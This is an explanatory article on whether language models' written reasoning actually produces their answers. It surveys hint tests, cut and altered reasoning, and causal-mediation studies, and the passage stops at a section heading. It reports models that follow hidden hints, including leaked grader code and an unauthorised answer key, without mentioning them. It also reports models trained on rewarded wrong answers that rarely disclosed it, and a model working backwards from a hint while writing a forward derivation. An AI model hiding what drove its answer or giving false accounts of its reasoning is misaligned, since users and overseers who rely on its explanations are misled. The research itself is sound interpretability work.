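# Do a language model's written reasons produce its decisions?

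## What would it mean for a written reason to have produced an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they often give reasons when they answer a question. Step-by-step reasoning written before the final answer is called chain of thought. If a user asks afterwards why the model answered as it did, the reply is an after-the-fact explanation. People use both to check a model's work and to decide how far to trust it, which assumes that the written reasons are connected to the answer. That connection may be weak or absent. Models sometimes write a fluent case for an answer that they reached for other reasons, which researchers call post-hoc rationalization.

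Suppose a hospital is hiring a purchasing manager and gives a model two résumés, B's first and then A's. The model recommends B and cites three qualifications: ten years of buying medical supplies, a supply-chain certificate and experience running a team. B has all three, and the job requires them. But the model may have chosen B because B's résumé came first.

The hospital is imaginary, but order does sway models in this way. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of résumés from the same profession, across 70 professions, and asked for the better candidate. The models chose the one listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured the first. But the direction varies. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four newer models, and all four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came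 second. In *Fragile Preferences* (2025), models leaned towards the first option when the options were good and towards later ones when the options were poor. So the hospital cannot tell from the general pattern whether order affected the decision in B's case, or in which direction.

### How earlier text feeds later text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in every token so far, the user's question included, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general rule: the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Grouping the tokens into a question Q, some reasoning R and an answer A turns the rule into

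P(R, A | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The first factor is the probability of the reasoning given the question. The second is the probability of the answer given the question and the reasoning. The model can use both the question and the reasoning when it writes its answer, and the formula doesn't determine how much it uses either.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have produced that answer, and can at best accurately describe what did.

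Reasoning written before the answer can help produce it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes such reasoning as a way of moving results out of the network's hidden computation and into a sequence of tokens that later computation can reuse. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, compares the written tokens to an external memory. It cites a finding by Cabannes and colleagues about "iteration heads", components of the network that carry interim results forward from earlier steps, for instance from "Step 4" while the model is writing "Step 5". The text can have an effect even if the reader never sees it. Users of OpenAI's reasoning models cannot see the reasoning tokens, but those tokens still take up space in the context from which the model writes its reply.

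But later computation can also proceed without using the written steps, as *Understanding LLM Failures* acknowledges, and the survey describes several pathways running in parallel, including shortcuts. A model can also represent a later word before it writes the words leading up to it. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked inside one of its models as it completed a rhyming couplet. Before the second line began, the network already represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers removed that representation, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". A model might likewise represent an answer before it writes the reasons for it.

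### Two routes from question to answer

Researchers draw the possibilities as a causal graph. An arrow from one item to another means that changing the first, while holding everything else constant, would change the second.

```
question ────> reasoning ────> answer
    │                            ^
    └────────────────────────────┘
```

One route passes through the reasoning, and the other goes straight from question to answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats the direct route as a shortcut: the bypassed reasoning may look sensible, and may even correlate with the answer, without being the computation that produced it. The written comparison of the two résumés led to the recommendation of B if the decision went through the reasoning. If the decision took the shortcut, the model would have recommended B whatever comparison it had written.

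The order of the résumés could also affect the answer through the reasoning. B's position might lead the model to write more about B's strengths than A's, and that lopsided text might then lead it to recommend B. The reasons would have helped produce the answer without including why they favour B. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found this kind of effect in experiments that added hints to questions. Reasoning that never mentioned the hint still carried part of the hint's influence on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* defines reasoning as necessary if disturbing it changes the answer, sufficient if it determines the answer, and complete if it captures everything in the question that bears on the answer. The lopsided comparison could be necessary, and even sufficient, without being complete.

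To find out which arrows are active, one changes a single item and holds the others fixed. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, did this by corrupting the reasoning in one set of runs and altering the instruction in another. The two tests have four possible outcomes:

| Pattern | Does corrupting the reasoning change the answer? | Does altering the instruction change the answer? | Interpretation |
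|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The reasoning explains an answer that has another source |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | Both routes are active |
| Isolation | No | No | Neither matters, as with a memorised answer |

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on two kinds of arithmetic. On multiplication, replacing the model's reasoning with randomised steps cut accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%. On addition, the same change lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.4%, but suggesting a wrong answer in the instruction lowered it to 82.6%. The same model therefore showed a causal chain on multiplication and a common cause on addition, though its written working might look equally careful in both.

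These labels are rough. A "no" in the table means only that one kind of tampering had no statistically significant effect. GPT-4 lost about 7% of its accuracy on a set of logic problems when its reasoning was randomised, and that counted as a "no". Another model lost under 2% on addition after the misleading remark, which counted as a "yes". Fu and colleagues think that real behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining, since these models can always draw on all the text before the current token.

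Measuring the size of each route's effect is therefore more informative than showing only which routes exist. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, to measure the two routes. The method needs an altered question (in one example, "Neptune" replaces "Vulcan") and the reasoning that goes with it. The direct effect is the change in the answer when the question is altered but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change in the answer when the original question is kept but the reasoning comes from the altered question.

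For the hospital, the altered question is the one with A's résumé first. Say the model recommends B with probability 0.9 in the original case. With A first and the original reasoning kept, the figure is 0.8. With B first and the reasoning taken from the swapped version, it is 0.4. The direct effect is then a drop of 0.1 and the indirect effect a drop of 0.5, so the order did most of its work by shaping what the model wrote. (The two effects need not add up to the total, because the question and the reasoning can interact.)

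### Convincing reasons and accurate ones

The usual terms for judging explanations come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think one with high plausibility and low faithfulness may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the actual basis for the prediction.

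Whether an explanation helps people doesn't show whether it reflects how a system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they could tell from them which outputs were right, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides.

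Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find a case where the explanation doesn't match the process. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. That seems right, but it leaves open what to measure, and they found no standard definition in the field. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) uses a proxy that needs only the model's text. The reasoning and the answer must take the same position, unless the text accounts for the change. Because a rationalization can also be coherent in this way, planting contrary reasoning must also make some difference to what follows.

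A written reason can justify an answer without having caused it. Anthropic's researchers found an example in arithmetic. When their model added 36 and 59, one pathway inside it estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. That method justifies the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but the network did not use it.

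B's three qualifications could likewise be good reasons to hire B without having caused the recommendation. The hospital can judge whether they justify hiring B by looking at the résumés and the job, without knowing anything about the model. Finding out whether they caused the recommendation requires evidence about the model, which the résumés don't provide. The order of two documents can also affect a recommendation, even though it isn't a reason to hire anyone.

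### Why reading is not enough

The model could list B's qualifications and then recommend B in exactly the same words whether or not the written list produced the recommendation. Close reading can't show which happened, because the difference lies in what the model would have written under different conditions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

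An intervention deliberately changes one part of the process to test what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can change the question, the written reasoning or the network itself. Anthropic's researchers changed the network while their model was naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model was using the state as an intermediate step to reach the capital. No one could have told from the answer "Austin" alone whether the model had done this or had memorised the reply.

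Changing the written reasoning is simpler. Researchers stop the model, edit the text and let it continue from the edited version. According to *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, the specific words were not crucial if the answer stays the same. This is reasonable, but the model may have a second way to reach the same answer that takes over only when the first one fails. An unchanged answer would then hide the part that the words normally play. A changed answer is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the answer depended on whatever the edit changed. Most such tests also treat the reasoning as a single block, a limitation that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes. They could not show, for example, that the certificate mattered to the recommendation but B's other two qualifications did not.

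### Three senses of authorship

"The model gave its own reasons" can mean that the model wrote the words, which is not always true. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, explains that the reasoning users see is a summary that a different model writes and the answering model never receives. If the hospital reads such a summary beneath the recommendation, the summary cannot have influenced the choice of B, though the hidden reasoning it condenses may have.

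The phrase can also mean that the process that wrote the words determined the decision. This is the causal question again, and it is separate from the question of who wrote the words. A model can write a rationalization that played no part in its decision. Text from another source can also influence what a model decides. Han and colleagues had an OpenAI model compose deliberately flawed arguments, then placed them at the start of other models' reasoning, as if those models had written them. Whenever a model followed the planted argument and changed its answer, an argument it hadn't written had helped determine that answer.

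Another sense is that an author stands behind a text and answers for what it says. A minister who delivers a speech written entirely by an aide still has to answer for it. It is less clear what this would mean for a model, and philosophical accounts of acting for a reason bear on that question.

For the recommendation of B, each sense requires a different kind of evidence. Records of which system generated the text would show who wrote the list of qualifications, and authorship verification, which compares writing styles, might show it too. Even conclusive evidence of authorship would not show whether the process that produced the words also determined the decision. To test that, the hospital would have to intervene, first by putting A's résumé on top and then by removing the qualifications from B's one at a time. To test whether the model stands behind its list, the hospital could offer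 it a candidate C with the same three qualifications, or tell it that B has none of them. If the model still recommended B and gave three new reasons, it would be hard to maintain that it had ever stood behind the old ones.

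## Do models mention the parts of a question that change their answers?

If putting A's résumé first usually led the model to recommend A, the hospital could check whether the written reasons mentioned the order. Researchers do this with thousands of questions. They change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, select the cases where the answer changes anyway, and check whether the written reasoning mentions that detail.

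In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) applied this method to chain of thought. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by solved examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. When the pattern of letters pointed to a wrong option, the models wrote detailed arguments for that option and never mentioned the pattern, so a reader looking for a mistake in the argument would have had no reason to check the order of the options.

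### The hint test

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option.
3. They keep the cases in which the model moves to the hinted option.
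4. Another language model, acting as judge, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it mentions the hint and relies on it.

There were six kinds of hint. In the four milder kinds, a Stanford professor favoured an option, the model appeared to have chosen it earlier, a black square marked it, or tags resembling a database record listed it as the answer. The other two were leaked code from the test's grading program, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there.

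Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, and adding a hint to each question changes 40 of its answers to the hinted option. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the rate of mentioning the hint is 25%. The other 60 answers don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

Some of the 40 may have switched by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Chen and colleagues estimate how many from the answers that switched to an option that was neither the original choice nor the hinted one. If 10 answers switched to the two such options, that is 5 per option, so about 5 of the 40 switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. The hint then accounts for 35 switches, and the corrected rate is 10 out of 35, or 29%. The correction assumes that chance switches are spread evenly across the options.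 This is doubtful when the hint is right, because a model that missed a question the first time may get it right the second time.

Averaged over the six kinds of hint, the rate of mentioning the hint was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. For the more troubling hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that included it, so a preference for short answers doesn't explain the omissions.

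The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. Some chains of thought favoured the right answer and then switched to the hinted one without explanation.

Anthropic points out that the questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. On a harder task, a model might need to write information down to use it. That is plausible, but in this test the models mentioned hints less often on the harder questions.

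### Why the rates differ so much

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds of hint that added text to the question moved 10,276 answers to the hinted option, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

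Young scored the same chains of thought in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what a professor believes, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint consisted of | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's verdict | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
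|---|---|---|
| An answer the model had supposedly given before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags containing the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. This is probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor, go through the options, and end with the professor's answer as though the argument had led there. A phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the reasoning depended on the professor may not. It is hard to say which verdict is right, because the judge has only the text, and it is an open question whether the text shows what the answer depended on.

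Estimates of how often DeepSeek R1 mentions the cues that change its answers vary widely with these choices. Chen and colleagues measured 39%. Chua and Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models do. Barez and colleagues report the figures from that paper as 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained as a reasoning model. Young obtained 74.8% with one scoring method and 94.8% with the other, and attributes the gap between 74.8% and Chen and colleagues' 39% to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

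Young's figures may also be higher because Young used only wrong hints, while Chen and colleagues used both right and wrong ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives the model something to discuss, while a right hint can go unmentioned. A percentage for how often R1 mentions hints therefore means little unless we know which hints and which judge were used. Comparisons between models within one experiment are more trustworthy because all the models were given the same questions and assessed by the same judge.

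It also matters which text a person reads. By a rough keyword count, the 12 models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero, so a user who saw only its final answers would learn nothing about the hint. This may be because models suppress the acknowledgement, as Young infers, or because final answers are often short and leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not there is a hint.

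Newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, still change their answers to match wrong hints. Newer Claude models do this less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, which leaves fewer cases for checking whether they mention the hint. The GPT-5.6 models do it fairly often and rarely mention the hint. But Anthropic and OpenAI now release only summaries of their latest models' reasoning, so the full reasoning may mention a hint that the summary omits.

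### Ordinary questions, without hints

People don't usually include answers in their questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences in questions with nothing added. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", on topics such as book lengths, film release dates and city locations. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other. Even a model with a false belief about X or Y should still give opposite answers.

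Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did not always mention the part of a question that changed its answer. When researchers asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it answered no, writing that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, this time writing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times. The first argument implies that the answer to the second question is yes, though each argument looks reasonable alone.

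The researchers collected ten answers to each question and flagged a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that type of question had to lean towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points from an even split. And the question it did worse on had to be the one whose correct answer went against the lean. These are some of the rates:

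| Model | Pairs flagged as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents just two pairs. Earlier versions of the study reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, which fell as the researchers removed ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous, so the lowest rates may not be meaningful.

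Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models lean towards yes or no on certain types of question and then write reasoning to fit. The flagged pairs can't establish this alone, because the definition of a flagged pair already requires a lean. Another explanation is that the model recalls different facts when the wording changes, such as one release date for a film in the first question and another in the second, and its answers really do follow from those facts. In a typical model, about half of the flagged pairs showed only this kind of inconsistency. But in about 18% the model used the same facts both times and changed the argument, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs of the lean inside the network before the reasoning began. They call their evidence preliminary and say they haven't settled the direction of causation.

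These rates are far lower than those from the hint tests, but the two can't be compared directly. The hint-test rates are shares of only the answers that the hint changed, while the rates in the table are shares of all the pairs, including the great majority that showed no bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% may therefore mean that it had few biases on questions about rivers and films, rather than that it discloses nearly everything that influences it.

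### Is an incomplete account an unfaithful one?

Barez and colleagues argue from results like these that a chain of thought is not an explanation of a model's decision unless further evidence supports it. To be faithful, they say, a chain of thought must (1) contain steps that matter to the answer, (2) contain reasoning that the answer depends on, (3) include all the critical causes, though not every computation, and (4) be sound by the standards of logic or the relevant field. The fourth condition fits poorly with the others, because a model could reason badly and describe its bad reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues say that this condition isn't strict.

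The best example for the view that written reasons are post-hoc rationalizations is a trigonometry problem that Anthropic's researchers gave Claude, with a hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. When the researchers traced the computation, they found that Claude had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The evidence here is that the computation ran in the opposite direction from the written steps, rather than that the written reasons left something out.

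A model's written reasoning can also fail to support a correct answer. Arcuschin and colleagues gave models problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which values of n an equation has whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which did not solve the equation, and then said that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The conclusion was correct, but the written reasoning contains no such examination.

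Barez and colleagues worry about this because other researchers rely on chains of thought. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning reflects what the model computes. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network computes many things at once, so a few paragraphs must leave most of them out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still be accurate about everything it includes.

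Zaman and Srivastava's first piece of evidence comes from applying other tests to the same chains of thought. In three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. Yet in many of these cases the answer changed when they replaced the reasoning with three dots or made the model unlearn one of the steps. They also measured how much of the hint's effect on the answer was direct and how much passed through the reasoning. The direct effect was generally larger when tags in the question gave the answer, and the effect through the reasoning was generally larger when black squares marked it.

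This is good evidence that the reasoning had some effect on the answer. But reasoning can affect an answer and still omit what shaped that reasoning, as the lopsided comparison of the two résumés did.

Their other main evidence is a measure called faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint. They have the model answer the same question 128 times. If n of those attempts end in the hinted answer, and c of the n mention the hint, then for that question

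faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the n all leave out the hint. The final score is an average over questions.

The idea is that a model that leaves out the hint only to save space should mention it eventually if given enough attempts, while a model whose reasoning is unfaithful should not. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's small model Gemma 3 scored close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was tags or black squares, all three barely improved even with more attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take this difference between hints as a sign that the measure separates incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning.

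But the score rises with k whenever some attempts mention the hint and others don't, whatever the reason. If n is 40 and c is 10, faithful@1 is 0.25, faithful@4 is 0.70 and faithful@16 is above 0.99, so with k = 16 a model that leaves out the hint three times in four would look almost perfectly faithful. If every attempt is equally likely to mention the hint, a chance of about 13% per attempt is enough to reach 0.9 in 16 attempts. The flat lines for the other hints could mean only that this chance was close to zero. The measure shows that a model can mention a hint, but a user who reads one answer needs to know how likely that answer is to mention it.

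The judge is also unreliable. When Zaman and Srivastava checked it against their own reading, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the tests that tamper with the reasoning, using chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions. That check didn't cover faithful@k, where each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to report a mention that isn't there.

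The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still have helped produce the answer, so Claude's 25% rate of mentioning hints doesn't mean that three-quarters of its reasoning was made up afterwards. But when the hint is left out, a reader can't learn from the text about something that changed the answer, whether the omission is called unfaithfulness or incompleteness.

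METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a weaker standard than either side. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it tests whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, even if it omits something relevant. The experiments suggest that it might. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose. A developer looking for signs of a dangerous plan may not need to know that the order of the options influenced an answer, but a rejected job applicant would need to know if something similar influenced the decision.

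### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Another way to judge an explanation is to test whether it lets a reader predict how the model would answer a changed version of the question. This property is called counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. The reader will expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If the model says that they don't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

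*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) divides the measure into two parts. Precision is how well the reader's predictions match what the model does. Generality is how far the explanation applies beyond the original question. A changed question doesn't count if the explanation gives the reader no basis for a prediction. An explanation that only restates the answer might therefore never mislead anyone, but it would have little generality.

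Readers can often guess a model's answer without any explanation, so the test needs a baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, then predicts the model's new answer. It predicts again after seeing the explanation. If a predictor got 70 out of 100 right the first time and 75 the second, only the 5 additional correct predictions would count in the explanation's favour.

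The earlier tests fit this pattern too. When a chain of thought never mentions the hint, a reader would expect the same answer without it, but in the cases that the test counts, the model had given a different one. A reader of Gemini's argument about hemispheres would expect it to answer yes to the reversed question. For the hospital, the three qualifications suggest that the model would still choose B if A's résumé were on top. If it wouldn't, the list has led the reader to a wrong prediction, whether one calls it unfaithful or incomplete. Developers can also train models to give explanations that pass such tests.

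The result depends on which changes the tester tries. Explanations of B's recommendation might do very well on changes to the qualifications and fail only when someone swaps the résumés. A tester who never tried the swap would give them a perfect score. Zaman and Srivastava note that a chain of thought can be good enough for prediction and still leave out a cue.

A false explanation can also help someone predict a model's answers correctly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. That description seems too generous. Claude's false account of adding by carrying the 1 would have let anyone predict its answers to other sums, as long as Claude got them right.

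## Does the answer change when the written reasoning is cut or altered?

The hospital could also leave both résumés alone and change the written comparison. It could stop the model after the sentence about B's ten years of buying medical supplies and ask for a recommendation. Or it could edit that sentence to say that B has never bought medical supplies, and let the model continue. If the model recommends B every time, it probably didn't need the comparison. Both tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and most later ones are variations on them.

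### Stopping the model early

Lanham and colleagues used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests, ranging from school science to algebra. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut each chain after every sentence, starting with no reasoning, and asked for an answer each time. Then they counted how often the early answer matched the one the model gave after the full chain.

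Suppose the answers match 40% of the time with no reasoning, 60% after a quarter of it, 80% after half and 95% after three-quarters. With all of the reasoning they match 100% of the time, by definition. If straight lines join these points on a graph, the area under them is

0.25 × [(0.40 + 0.60)/2 + (0.60 + 0.80)/2 + (0.80 + 0.95)/2 + (0.95 + 1.00)/2] ≈ 0.76

The score is the area over the curve, 1 − 0.76 = 0.24. A model whose answer never changed would score zero, and a higher score means more of the reasoning was needed to reach the final answer. The same numbers give 0.31 if the curve is drawn as a staircase, with each value held until the next cut.

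These are the results for five of the eight tests, with the scores for planted mistakes, which the next part explains:

| Test | Score when cutting | Score when planting a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
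| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning can change answers without improving them. LogiQA has the second-highest score for answer changes, but reasoning hardly affected accuracy there, so it must have turned right answers into wrong ones about as often as the reverse. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy.

The low score on ARC Easy is harder to interpret. The model got 96% of these questions right without reasoning, so its early answers would nearly always match its later ones. The model rarely needed the reasoning, but it may still have used it when it was there.

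Cutting the reasoning at one step also removes every later step. The test therefore measures how much all the removed steps matter together, as *LIFT* (2025) explains. Its advantage is that the remaining reasoning is all the model's own text, with no unnatural or inconsistent sentence added.

### Planting a mistake

In the other test, Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error. The original model continued from the altered sentence and gave its answer. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task was to find the share of the whole population with at least four, which is 7.2%. After 24% was changed to 20% in the reasoning, the model worked out 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%.

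Planted mistakes produced higher scores than cuts on all eight tests. This makes sense, because a cut only removes support for the answer, while a mistake gives the model something wrong to build on. The scores for mistakes may be too low, since the second model sometimes failed to write a plausible one, though Lanham and colleagues estimated that it succeeded at least 80% of the time.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, criticise tests that ask for the final answer in a separate message, because the model can then go back to the question and work out the answer afresh. In their version, the model has to continue directly from the altered step. It may ignore the error introduced there, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer.

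They ran this test on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using only questions it had answered correctly. The model followed the error 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its accuracy on the three sets had been 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it relied more on the written steps where its accuracy was lower.

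The kind of error might also explain this pattern, because only the school maths problems had altered numbers and operations. Jia and Mu therefore also tested verbal errors in school maths, which misled the model 6.5% of the time, and numerical errors in harder arithmetic, which misled it 64.5% of the time. Difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. It is much less certain how often the model openly corrected an error. When the model didn't follow an error, the judge classed it as ignoring the error in 4.0% to 89.2% of cases, depending on the judge's instructions.

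Task difficulty may also explain Lanham and colleagues' best-known result, that larger models depend less on their written reasoning. They compared the answers models gave with no reasoning and with their full reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less as models got larger and as the sums got easier, perhaps because a model that can already do a sum has little need for written working.

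Simple agreement between answers is a crude measure because a model that always picks option A will give the same answer whatever reasoning it writes. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) corrects for this by dividing the rate of agreement by a term that reflects the model's preference for certain answer letters.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by removing a single sentence and keeping the rest. They call the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer "necessity". They also show the model one sentence of its reasoning alone, and call the share of sentences that lead to the original answer "sufficiency". Their overall score is

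necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If a chain has six sentences, and two of them change the answer when removed while one is enough alone to give the answer, the score is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of 486 medical questions correctly, but removing a sentence from its reasoning changed the answer only 1.7% of the time. A single sentence was enough to recover the answer 88.9% of the time. These are the necessity figures for several models on two other tasks:

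| Model | Judging whether a review is positive | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that matter. They consider o4-mini's reasoning the most genuine, but the o4-mini figures look unreliable. When the model saw a review and one sentence of its own reasoning, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, although random guessing between the two possible verdicts would have matched about half the time. The scoring program may have been unable to read a verdict in many replies and counted them as changes, which would also inflate the 88.3%. The researchers had already found one error of this type. When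 they corrected the program for a task on news topics, Claude Opus's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

They attribute the high figures to reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. But the DeepSeek-R1 models they tested were distilled models, trained to imitate the output of a stronger model, R1. The comparison therefore can't show that reinforcement learning itself makes the difference.

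### Why a model may not miss a deleted sentence

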